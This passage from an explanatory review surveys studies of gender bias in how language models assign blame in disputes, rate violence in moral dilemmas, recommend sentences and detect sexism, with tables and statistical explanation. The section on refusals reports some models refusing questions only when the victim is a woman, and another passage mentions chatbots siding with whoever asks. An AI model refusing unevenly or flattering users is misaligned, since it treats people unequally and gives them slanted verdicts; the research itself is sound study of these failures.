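| Qwen3-8B | 25.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (before post-training) | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.4 | 6.7 |

Si and colleagues conclude that increasing model size worsens the bias. In intimate conflicts the first four rows support this, but in public conflicts the full-blame gap shrinks with size and disappears at 8 billion parameters. The smallest model also fully blamed only 19% of men and 16% of women in intimate conflicts, which left little room for a gap.

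A fairer comparison is between Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from the main test, because both belong to the same instruction-tuned series. The larger model's gap was wider in intimate conflicts (32.5 points compared with 25.6) and narrower in public ones (9.4 compared with 12.9). Larger models do not remove the bias, but the evidence that they worsen it is limited to conflicts between couples.

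*Real Men are Tough* (2026) also found that model size had mixed effects. Larger models were less likely to endorse norms of masculinity when asked about them directly, but they showed a stronger bias directed at men when they had to draw conclusions from a scenario with uncertain evidence.

The evidence that post-training contributes to the bias is stronger. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Instruct are the same size, so comparing them is better than comparing GPT-2 XL with much larger modern models. The gap in intimate conflicts more than tripled, from 7.5 points in the base model to 25.6 in the post-trained one. The base model used slightly more condemning words for women than for men, and the post-trained model reversed this. In public conflicts, the full-blame gap grew only a little and the gap in condemning words shrank. Post-training may therefore teach models something specific about how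 to respond to couples, though this comparison covers only one family of models from one company.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its gap was wider than Qwen3-4B-Instruct's in intimate conflicts but about half as wide in public ones, so reasoning first doesn't necessarily make a model's verdict fairer.

### A swap that changes two people

In the intimate scenarios, changing the narrator from a woman to a man also changes the boyfriend to a girlfriend. As Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026) points out, the test therefore cannot separate two possible biases. A model might be harsher on men who do wrong or more protective of women who are wronged, and either bias could produce the whole 23-point gap.

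The public scenarios give the other person no gender, and the gap there is 6 points. The 17-point difference between the two gaps may not be due to protectiveness alone, because the public scenarios also involve different misconduct and weaker ties between the people. The model may also infer a gender when none is given. If it treats a man's unnamed coworker as a woman, protectiveness could contribute to the 6-point gap as well.

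### Four versions of each dispute

Sharma and colleagues separate the two biases by changing one person's gender at a time. Their stories come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with exactly one opponent and at least 70% agreement among voters.

In one post, the narrator's boyfriend keeps dropping his used contact lenses around the house, and the narrator has started picking them up and dropping them on him. The four versions pair a male or female narrator with a boyfriend or girlfriend. If the model excuses a narrator of the same gender for doing this to a boyfriend but not to a girlfriend, the narrator's gender cannot be the reason.

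The table shows the share of posts in which each model blamed the narrator:

| Model | Man against man | Man against woman | Woman against man | Woman against woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Changing the narrator makes little difference. Making the opponent a woman raises the rate of blame for narrators of both genders, in every model.

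GPT-5 mini's flips lead to the same conclusion. Its net effect of 4.8% in women's favour is the average across two sets of 22,532 comparisons, one changing the opponent's gender and the other the narrator's. Changing the opponent's gender produced 2,263 flips in women's favour and 447 against, a net effect of 8.1%. Changing the narrator's gender produced 1,239 in their favour and 879 against, a net effect of 1.6%.

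GAMA-Bench's intimate test compares a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man, so both people's genders change. In the table, the same comparison for GPT-5 mini is 23% against 13%, and about 8 of the 10 points' difference comes from the opponent's gender. Across the four models, the opponent's gender accounts for roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the gap. Most of GAMA-Bench's 23-point gap could therefore be due to protectiveness towards women, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of conflict.

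Sharma and colleagues call the overall pattern a "women-are-wonderful" effect, a psychology term for people's tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men. The term usually refers to how people see a woman they are judging. The larger effect here concerns a woman the model was not asked to judge, and is closer to what psychologists call moral chivalry.

### What counts as blame

The models could only blame or excuse the narrator, and "everyone's at fault" counted as blaming the narrator. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to pay for the extra rent and debt. GPT-5 mini excused a male narrator when the partner was his boyfriend. When the partner was his girlfriend, it blamed him but explained that both people were at fault. A changed verdict can therefore mean that the narrator now shares the blame, which is a smaller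 change than going from blameless to solely at fault.

The harsher verdict is not always wrong. Llama-70B blamed narrators in only 8% of cases overall. Reddit's voters had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where the model switched to blaming the narrator after the opponent was changed to a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. The voters saw only the original genders, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, in some of the posts where the verdict changed, the model may have judged the conduct towards a woman correctly and been too forgiving of the same conduct towards a man.

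When GPT-4o rewrote a story to change the narrator's gender, it also changed the gender of the narrator's spouse, even if the spouse was a bystander. If a man's pregnant wife appeared in the story, the narrator was pregnant in the woman's version. Such changes affect the narrator comparisons more than the opponent ones. The 8% of rewrites that failed to convey the narrator's intended gender would make the narrator effect look somewhat smaller than it is, but they are too few to explain a fivefold difference.

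The forum's own verdicts are not an obvious source of the bias. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, studied how readers of the same forum judged male and female narrators and found no gender bias. But the narrator's gender has only a small effect in the models too, and the study leaves open whether Reddit's readers are harsher on people who wrong a woman.

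### Large odds ratios and few changed verdicts

To estimate both effects together, Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression for each model. It predicts the odds of blame, meaning the probability that the model blames the narrator divided by the probability that it does not:

*log(odds of blame) = β₀ + β₁ × (narrator is a woman) + β₂ × (opponent is a woman) + β₃ × (both are women) + uᵢ*

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. The term uᵢ is the model's baseline tendency to assign blame in post *i*, regardless of gender, so the other terms compare versions of the same post. Raising *e* to the power of β₁ or β₂ gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of blame change. For GPT-5 mini, β₂ was 2.22, so a female opponent multiplied the odds of blame by about 9.2. The coefficient β₃ was close to zero for GPT-5 mini and not statistically significant for any model,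 so the opponent's gender had about the same effect for male and female narrators.

| Model | Odds ratio, female narrator | Odds ratio, female opponent | Net effect of narrator's gender | Net effect of opponent's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 9.2 | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-70B | 0.48 | 8.1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 3.5 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.91 | 2.7 | 1.1% | 9.4% |

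Qwen-32B has the smallest odds ratio for a female opponent but the largest net effect. Llama-70B's odds ratio is three times as high as Qwen-32B's, but its net effect is less than half as large.

This is because odds ratios describe single posts, and most posts are far from the point where a verdict would change. GPT-5 mini's β₀ is −9.75, which means that the probability of blame is about 1 in 17,000 for a typical post about a conflict between two men. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the probability to about 1 in 1,900, so the model still excuses the narrator almost every time. If a borderline post starts with a 25% probability of blame, or odds of 1 to 3, the same multiplication raises the probability to about 75%. Few posts are borderline for GPT-5 mini, but many are for Qwen-32B.

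Across all posts with a male narrator, a female opponent raised GPT-5 mini's rate of blame from 14% to 23%, which increases the odds by a factor of only 1.8. Both 1.8 and 9.2 are correct, but 1.8 describes the whole collection, including posts where gender could not have changed the verdict. It would be false to say that the model is "nine times as likely" to blame someone who wrongs a woman.

The figure of 9.2 also depends on the regression's assumption that posts' tendencies to attract blame follow a bell curve. A simpler estimate for matched pairs divides the number of flips in one direction by the number in the other. For GPT-5 mini's opponent comparisons, this gives 2,263 ÷ 447, or about 5.1. For Llama-70B it gives 4.4 instead of 8.1, and for Qwen-32B both methods give 2.7. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the size of the largest odds ratios is less certain.

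### Couples, cultures and workplaces

Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which might affect a model's judgement. Across all posts, blame rose when a boyfriend became a girlfriend, whether the other partner was a man or a woman. Greater leniency within same-sex couples would not explain this alone, because it would raise blame when the other partner was a man but lower it when she was a woman.

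Sharma and colleagues also reran the regression on the 6,855 posts that clearly did not involve a romantic relationship. The opponent effect held in all four models, with odds ratios from 2.1 for Qwen-32B to 4.2 for Llama-70B. These ratios are noticeably lower than in the original regression, so romantic conflicts contribute substantially to the overall result. The narrator effect held in three models and was just short of statistical significance in Qwen-32B.

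The effect also appeared under persona prompting, in which the researchers told the models to answer as a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries. On a sample of 766 posts, the opponent effect was positive and significant in all 57 combinations for each of three models. The researchers left out the DeepSeek model because it excused almost everyone and so produced too few flips. The effect was no weaker for personas from countries with greater gender equality, but these personas may not closely reflect how people in those countries reason.

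The opponent effect was stronger than average in conflicts about communication and relationships, and weaker in conflicts within families. In the 1,027 posts about work, its size did not differ significantly from the rest in any model. Many sexism complaints concern colleagues, and this result gives no reason to expect a weaker effect at work.

However, complaints also differ from these posts in who tells the story: usually the person harmed by the conduct, rather than the person whose conduct is in question, as in both studies. Chatbots tend to agree with the user, so a model might side with a man who reports mistreatment simply because he is the one asking, but neither study tested this.

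### Harm, sympathy and reasonableness

Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the opponent from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, using 15% of the posts, to find out what changes along with the verdict. The models rated a female opponent as more deserving of sympathy than a male one (by 0.42 to 0.50 points, depending on the model), more harmed (0.29 to 0.47) and more reasonable in her actions (0.29 to 0.49). They also rated her as more vulnerable, more in need of protection, less responsible for the conflict and less in control of it. All seven differences were in the same direction in all four models.

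These shifts are small, and they also occurred in posts where the verdict stayed the same. GPT-5 mini's sympathy rating for a male narrator's opponent rose by 0.69 points in posts where the verdict changed to blame the narrator, and by 0.41 in posts where it still excused him. Gender seems to shift the whole assessment slightly but change the verdict only in some cases.

Ratings of sympathy, reasonableness and harm best predicted a flip. Each was a significant predictor in three of the four models, regardless of the narrator's gender. Ratings of vulnerability and the need for protection predicted flips less consistently. The models gave these ratings in response to a separate prompt, so a link between a rating and a flip does not show that one caused the other.

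### Why the effect sizes differ

A paper at the 2026 workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP) found a much smaller gap. According to Popular AI, models in the paper's controlled relationship scenarios assigned men an average of 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7, about 2% of the scale. The gap varied with the model and the relationship norm at issue. It could be much larger than the average for some models or norms, particularly if others led to more fault being assigned to women.

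The 0.16-point difference is hard to compare with GAMA-Bench's 23 percentage points because the two studies measured different things. Within GAMA-Bench, for the same answers to the same intimate scenarios, the severity rating differed by 0.40 points, or 10% of its range, while full blame differed by 23 percentage points. A category such as "fully to blame" has a cut-off, so a small shift in ratings can move many cases across it. Suppose 100 cases have fault ratings spread evenly between 4 and 5, and a rating of 5 or higher counts as full blame. Adding 0.16 to every rating would move 16 cases into full blame. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 7, it would move only about two.

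The choice of cases also affects how many are close calls. Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose disputes on which most readers agreed, which leaves out many of the cases where gender might change the judgement. Si and colleagues wrote stories in which the narrator has done wrong but offers excuses that a model can reasonably accept or reject. Their intimate test also changes both people's genders, so it adds the two biases together.

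A model's general strictness also limits how large a gender gap it can show. Kimi 2.5 had the smallest gap in GAMA-Bench's intimate conflicts, but it fully blamed 96% of men and 88% of women, which left little room for a larger one. Its odds of fully blaming men were about 3 times its odds for women. For Doubao the ratio was about 5, even though its gap in percentage points was five times as large as Kimi's. The DeepSeek model in Sharma and colleagues' study also had little room for a gap, because it blamed hardly anyone.

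There is no single figure for how much more LLMs blame men. For someone choosing a model to assess disputes, the useful figure is the share of verdicts that change when the genders are swapped, measured on cases like their own with the wording and answer options they plan to use.

### Whether protectiveness is benevolent sexism

Taking a woman's side can still be benevolent sexism if it treats her as weak or in need of protection. Some of the ratings fit this description closely, because the models rated a female opponent as more vulnerable, more in need of protection and less in control of events than a male one when the conduct was identical.

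The treatment of female wrongdoers in GAMA-Bench can be read the same way. When a model explains a woman's misconduct by her insecurity but holds a man accountable for his misconduct, it treats her as less responsible for her actions. In the cliff road example, Kimi 2.5 praised the female driver for embodying a situation that "triggers protective instincts in many people" and for letting the other driver be the hero.

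Other findings fit less well with a protective bias towards women. The models also rated women's actions as more reasonable, which implies good judgement rather than weakness. These ratings predicted flips more consistently than vulnerability ratings did. A general tendency to view women favourably would explain this better than a protective bias.

People with benevolently sexist attitudes also tend to reward women who keep to traditional roles, so a model that had learned those attitudes should favour women less in egalitarian couples. Levy and colleagues found no such change, although they tested models from 2024. In the GeBNLP result, the gap did vary with the relationship norm, which may conflict with that finding.

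Violence plausibly does more harm to women, given average differences in strength, and this could justify some of the models' harsher judgements when the victim is a woman. GAMA-Bench offers some support, since minor violence had the largest gaps in condemning words and in the severity of warnings. But minor violence also had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points, while invasion of privacy had the largest, at 26. Physical danger can't explain why reading a girlfriend's messages should be so much more blameworthy than reading a boyfriend's, or why the verdict about contact lenses should differ.

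Sharma and colleagues conclude that benevolent attitudes may contribute to the pattern but do not fully account for it, which seems right. The two explanations, protectiveness and a general good opinion of women, predict different results when the woman is plainly the stronger party, such as a manager in a dispute with a junior employee. Only protectiveness should fade in that case.

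## Gender-swap experiments on violence and punishment

Most everyday disputes have a clear answer, so swapping someone's gender often leaves the verdict unchanged even if the model is biased. A bias is easier to see in extreme dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to hurt an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe. The model must weigh that person's suffering against a fixed benefit, and the victim has done nothing for the model to judge. If the model finds violence more acceptable when the victim is a man, it has given his suffering less weight.

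### GPT-4 and the nuclear apocalypse

Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it was "ok" to do various things to a person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 answered each question 50 times, each time in a new chat, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It always answered 1 for harassing a woman. Its answers averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person, so it objected more to harassing a woman than to sacrificing a person.

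The researchers suspected that the model was reacting to the kinds of violence that feature in debates about gender equality, so they compared abuse, which is central to those debates, with torture, which is not. They ran each combination of act and victim 20 times. Abusing a woman again scored 1, while abusing a man averaged 4.2. Torture averaged 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that chance could explain. With so few runs, the true gap for torture could be as large as 1.2 points, but it was clearly smaller than the 3.2-point gap for abuse.

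Harassing someone is an odd way to stop a nuclear war, so the answers might have been reactions to an absurd question. The last experiment gives a reason for the violence. A bomb will explode unless an expert enters a code generated from the stress markers of one particular person, who is sitting in a nearby café. Getting the markers means kidnapping and physically hurting that person. The expert is either Andrew or Amanda, and the victim is either Adam or Anna. These are GPT-4's average ratings, two of which follow from the differences that Fulgu and Capraro report:

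| | Adam is the victim | Anna is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew uses violence | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda uses violence | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The victim's gender changes the rating by 2.1 or 3.3 points, depending on the expert's gender, and the expert's gender changes it by 1.35 or 2.55 points, depending on the victim's. By contrast, in the everyday disputes that Sharma and colleagues studied, the gender of the person whose conduct was judged made little difference.

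GPT-4 showed no such bias when Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts by how wrong they were. In 18 of 20 runs it put sacrificing a person first, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and it treated male and female victims alike. They conclude that the bias is implicit. However, listing "abuse a woman" next to "abuse a man" makes the test's purpose obvious, and the model may have answered accordingly.

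### Ten newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the abuse and torture questions with the ten models from their phrase experiment. They ran each question 50 times and told the models to reply with only a number. The averages were:

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
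| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven models had a statistically significant gender gap for at least one act, and all seven rated hurting a man as more acceptable than hurting a woman. When the same models guessed whether a boy or a girl wrote a phrase, they had chosen boys more often in some cases and girls in others.

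The gap averages 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, but few models are close to these averages. For abuse, Qwen3.6 has a gap of 6 points, the largest the scale allows, while Claude Fable 5 has a gap of 0.27. For torture, GPT-5.5 accounts for more than half of the total gap across the ten models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly agreed with torturing a woman in every run, yet its average rating for abusing her was 1.48. Torture is a severe form of abuse, so a consistent concern for women's suffering could not produce both answers. Five other models also rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than abusing her, though by smaller margins.

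Claude Fable 5's gaps are statistically significant mainly because its answers barely vary. Its torture gap of 0.10 is what would result if every answer in one condition were a 5 and the other condition had forty-five 5s and five 6s. Mistral Small 4 also averages near the middle of the scale, but in three of the four conditions its answers cover almost the whole range, so someone who asked it once could get nearly any verdict.

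### No gap, but opposite verdicts

Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot strongly disagreed in all 200 of their runs, and DeepSeek V4-Flash strongly agreed in all 200. All three have a gender gap of zero because the gap only compares a model's answers for women with its answers for men. The answers from Llama and Copilot are consistent with a rule of never using violence against an innocent person, and DeepSeek's are consistent with a rule of doing whatever prevents the most deaths. Both rules treat women and men alike, but at most one of them can be right about the dilemma.

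DeepSeek could still lean towards protecting women, but the scale might hide this because ratings for hurting a man cannot go above 7. A scenario with a smaller catastrophe, such as one that threatened ten people, might reveal a difference.

### Refusals only for female victims

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer five times when asked about abusing a woman and three times when asked about torturing one. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 times it was asked about abusing a woman. Neither model refused when the victim was a man. If refusals were equally likely for either gender, the chance that all 16 of Fable 5's refusals would involve women is about 1 in 65,000.

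Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that the political prominence of violence against women affects both the ratings and the models' willingness to answer. This effect may arise through training, because developers teach models to decline requests that look harmful, and "abuse a woman" may resemble more of the training examples than "abuse a man" does.

The averages exclude refusals, which matters most for Fable 5. If each refusal counted as a 1 (strong disagreement), its rating for abusing a woman would fall from 4.79 to 3.58, and the gap between the two questions would grow from 0.27 to about 1.5. This is an upper bound, because a refusal doesn't necessarily mean strong disagreement. Still, Fable 5 treats the two questions less equally than its average ratings suggest.

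### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 19 models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They could compare the answers with about 40 million human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment built on the same dilemma. They wrote 460 scenarios, translated them into 107 languages and presented the two options in both orders. The gender scenarios offered a choice between otherwise similar people, such as a female and a male doctor.

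Each model received six scores, including how often it saved women over men, the young over the old, and more people over fewer. The researchers then measured how far these were from the human figures:

*Misalignment = √(sum of (model's share − human share)² over the six preferences)*

The misalignment score can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. Of the six preferences, the preference for saving women had the highest correlation with misalignment, at 0.87, so the models furthest from human choices tended to protect women most.

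Some of that correlation comes from the formula itself, because gender is one of its six terms. The correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a typical model favours women. Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, which differed from them mainly on gender.

### Sentencing for partner violence

According to Bolzoni and Capraro's summary, Lam and Mesch's *Virtual Judgments* (2026) found that several current models recommended more lenient treatment for women who had committed partner violence, but not for women who had committed other offences. *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) reports a similar result for six models, including Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Given identical facts about an aggravated assault in a domestic setting, the models consistently recommended lower sentences for a female offender and rated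 her as less of a threat to the community. The framing of the prompt also affected their recommendations.

*Automate or Assist?* (2024), a study of US death penalty trials, notes that most research finds courts give women lighter sentences than men for comparable crimes, although the results for more violent crimes are inconclusive. One explanation, chivalry theory, attributes this leniency to benevolent sexism. Herzog and Oreg write in *Chivalry and the Moderating Effect of Ambivalent Sexism* that the theory predicts leniency particularly for women who fulfil stereotypical female roles.

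A woman who assaults her partner hardly fits such a role, so chivalry towards female offenders does not easily explain leniency that appears only in partner violence. Less concern for male victims would explain it better, because changing the offender's gender in a heterosexual couple also changes the victim's. *Lady Injustice*, a study of mock jurors in a partner homicide case, adds to evidence that courts systematically disadvantage men whose female partners are violent towards them.

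### Where the asymmetry comes from

Models may have learned from human writing to protect women, since people show a similar tendency. In *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) asked 50 Americans whether they would push a man or a woman off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and 88% chose the man. They found the same tendency with real money, when 57 volunteers each received £20 and could give up some of it to reduce another person's electric shocks. Volunteers who watched a woman receive the shocks gave up £11.24 on average, compared with £7.46 for those who watched a man.

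However, the human evidence is mixed, and *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* cites research that found no bias or a bias in favour of men. The effects can also be modest. In *Worth the Risk?*, Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023) described to participants a workplace programme that reduced mistreatment overall but harmed some employees psychologically. Support averaged 4.51 out of 7 when the harmed employees were men and 3.94 when they were women, and female participants accounted for nearly all of this difference. Three of the ten models had abuse gaps of more than 5 points on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough because the harm in the study was far milder than abuse, but human chivalry can explain the direction of the models' bias much more easily than its size.

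Fulgu and Capraro attribute the gender gap to post-training. They argue that ordinary chivalry would protect women from torture as much as from abuse, whereas training that stresses violence against women would mainly affect judgements of acts people associate with such violence. GPT-4's answers fit this argument, as do those of most newer models with a gap. However, GPT-5.5's gap is nearly as large for torture as for abuse, and Mistral Small 4's is significant only for torture. Fulgu and Capraro also cite an experiment in which the decision-maker's gender did not affect people's judgements of such dilemmas, so GPT-4's preference for Amanda over Andrew is unlikely to have come from people.

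This evidence is indirect. Qwen3's gap in quarrels between couples widened after post-training, which supports the explanation, but no published study appears to have compared a model's answers to these violence dilemmas before and after post-training. Jin and colleagues came closest by altering four open models to refuse less often. The altered models' choices were closer to people's, but this result combines all six preferences and does not show that the gender bias shrank. Bolzoni and Capraro now raise the possibility that models amplify a human intuition already present in their training data. Capraro, interviewed by Dolan (2026) for *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, also warned against assuming that today's models behave exactly as GPT-4 did.

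Making people choose between a man and a woman could also turn a slight preference into a large gap. FeldmanHall and colleagues ran a second version of the footbridge experiment in which each of 152 people read about only one bystander. On a 10-point scale, their willingness to push averaged 3.3 for the man and 3.0 for the woman, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People with only a slight preference for saving the woman may nearly all choose to push the man when they have to pick one.

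Jin and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which likewise turns a model's slight preference into the same choice every time. A model's choice can also change with the wording. When Jin and colleagues put each dilemma to two Llama 3 models in five paraphrases, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) also adapted the Moral Machine but found Llama 3 especially far from human values, while Jin and colleagues found it among the closest.

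Question format does not fully explain the bias, because Bolzoni and Capraro gave all ten models the same questions and the abuse gaps still ranged from 0 to 6 points. GPT-4's bias also persisted in the bomb scenario, which gave a concrete reason for the violence. The three explanations are compatible. A human tendency could set the direction of the bias, post-training could make models react more strongly to "abuse" than to "torture", and requiring a number could exaggerate both effects. Testing the same model before and after post-training, with free-text answers as well as numbers, would help separate these explanations.

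### From dilemmas to real complaints

Someone assessing a complaint has to decide what happened and how serious it was. Whether the mistreatment might have saved the world never comes up. A better guide to such judgements is a study by Prama and colleagues, who took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and produced four versions of each by changing the genders. The narrator is always the victim. Four models then answered a questionnaire about each version, including whether it described intimate partner violence. The table shows how often they said yes:

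| Model | Man hurts woman | Woman hurts man | Man hurts man | Woman hurts woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

As expected from the dilemmas, all four models recognised violence less often when a woman hurt a man than when a man hurt a woman. But the differences are small, at most 4 percentage points (19 of the 475 posts). For Gemini and Llama they are under one point, which could easily be noise.

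The pattern across the columns also differs from the one in the dilemmas. When the perpetrator was a man, no model recognised violence more often for a female victim than for a male one. When the victim was a man, changing the perpetrator from a man to a woman lowered recognition by 3.6 to 5.7 points in every model. These results look more like an association between men and violence than a special concern for women.

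The study has no expert judgements to show which answers were right, and it gives two different version names for the GPT model. Gemini's results for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten questions, which may be an error in the data.

Even so, the dilemmas seem to be a poor guide to which models will treat complaints equally. Llama 4 Scout rejected all violence in the dilemmas, whoever the victim was. On the Reddit posts, however, Llama 4 labelled the perpetrator as intending to exert power and control in 31.9% of cases when a man hurt a woman and 21.7% when a woman hurt a man. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a clear gap in the dilemmas, but Gemini 3's figures for the posts were nearly equal (31.2% and 30.7%). The versions may not match exactly, but a company that chose Llama over Gemini based on the dilemmas could get the model that treats complaints less equally.

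## Labelled-data tests of how well models recognise sexism

Researchers test how well a model recognises sexism by comparing its answers with human labels and counting the mistakes. This shows which answers were right, whereas a gender-swap test shows only whether the model's answer changes with gender. Most research on detecting sexism uses human labels, and its results apply most directly to the downstream task of flagging sexist posts.

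### Scoring a model against human labels

GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, supplies a convenient example. Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025), in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, had LLMs sort 1,440 comments from the site. People had judged 440 of these sexist or misogynistic and 1,000 neutral. GPT-4o, the best of the models, gave these answers:

| | Model flagged it | Model passed it |
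|---|---|---|
| Harmful (440 comments) | 337 | 103 |
| Neutral (1,000 comments) | 6 | 994 |

The six neutral comments that GPT-4o flagged are false positives, or false alarms. The 103 harmful comments that it passed are false negatives, or misses. Researchers usually reduce such a table to three figures:

*Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 337 ÷ 343 = 98.3%*

*Recall = correct flags ÷ all harmful comments = 337 ÷ 440 = 76.6%*

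*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.86*

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. F1 combines precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two. A model that flagged a single comment, correctly, would have a precision of 100% but an F1 below 0.01. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is less useful when one label is common. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, but a model that never flagged anything would have been right 69% of the time.

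These figures probably overstate how well GPT-4o recognises sexism. Dev and colleagues rewrote the prompt about 20 times, guided by the models' errors on the same collection of comments, so the final version may work better on those comments than on new ones.

Precision also depends on how common sexism is. In this collection 31% of the comments are harmful, whereas *Online Anti-sexist Speech* cites estimates that abuse makes up between 0.001% and 1% of posts on mainstream platforms. If GPT-4o kept the same miss and false-alarm rates on 100,000 comments, of which 1% were harmful, it would correctly flag 766 of the 1,000 harmful comments and wrongly flag 594 of the other 99,000. Its precision would fall from 98% to 56%. The estimate is rough because it rests on six false alarms, but it shows why a model that does well in a test can still wrongly flag many people.

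### Errors about women and errors about men

An overall score can hide a large difference between how well a model recognises sexism against women and against men. In the English part of the collection by Luo and colleagues, sexist comments about women outnumber those about men by about six to one. In a hypothetical test with 600 sexist remarks about women and 100 about men, a model that recognises 90% of the remarks about each group and raises 50 false alarms has an F1 of 0.91. If it recognised only 40% of the remarks about men, with everything else unchanged, its F1 would still be 0.87.

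The obvious remedy is to score the two groups separately, as Luo and colleagues did for misogyny (contempt for women) and misandry (contempt for men). They used only comments that people had already judged sexist. These are the F1 scores of the LLMs they tested, which date from 2022 and 2023:

| Model | Misogyny, English | Misandry, English | Misogyny, Chinese | Misandry, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
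| ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Baichuan | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ChatGLM | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama | 0.69 | 0.19 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Alpaca | 0.85 | 0.17 | Not reported | Not reported |

The gap in the English columns is weaker evidence than it looks that models recognise sexism against women and overlook sexism against men. Alpaca, in the last row, labelled every comment as both misogyny and misandry, so it distinguished nothing, yet it has nearly the same gap as the other models.

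The gap in F1 scores comes from how common misogyny and misandry are among the comments. A model that applies a label to every comment has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of comments the label fits. That share was about 75% for misogyny and 9% for misandry, so this model would have F1 scores of about 0.85 and 0.17. ChatGPT's scores were only slightly higher. Across the Chinese collection, misogyny and misandry are about equally common among the sexist comments (37% and 35%), and the gap disappears.

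Miss rates allow a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on how common each kind of comment is. In English, ChatGPT missed 4% of misogyny and 8% of misandry in hostile comments. In mild ones, it missed 9% of misogyny and 38% of misandry, but the misandry figure comes from only about ten comments. The low miss rates for hostile comments are weak evidence of good judgement, because ChatGPT applied both labels so freely. It applied the misandry label to 59% of the hostile comments that were not misandry, and the misogyny label to 70% of those that were not misogyny.

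These scores therefore weakly support Luo and colleagues' suspicion that English training text contains too little misandry. A better test would use current models and equal numbers of remarks about each gender, including harmless ones.

Sorting errors by the target's gender is also complicated, because 47% of the English sexist comments aimed at men expressed contempt for women. Luo and colleagues' definition of misogyny includes scorn for anything feminine in a man, so mocking a man as unmanly counts as misogyny with a male target.

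### The EXIST and EDOS collections

Much of the research uses one of two labelled collections. One comes from EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a yearly competition, and contains 10,034 tweets in English and Spanish. Teams train their systems on part of it and then label 2,076 tweets whose labels they haven't seen. Six people judged each tweet, and the usual scoring takes the majority view and leaves out tweets with tied votes.

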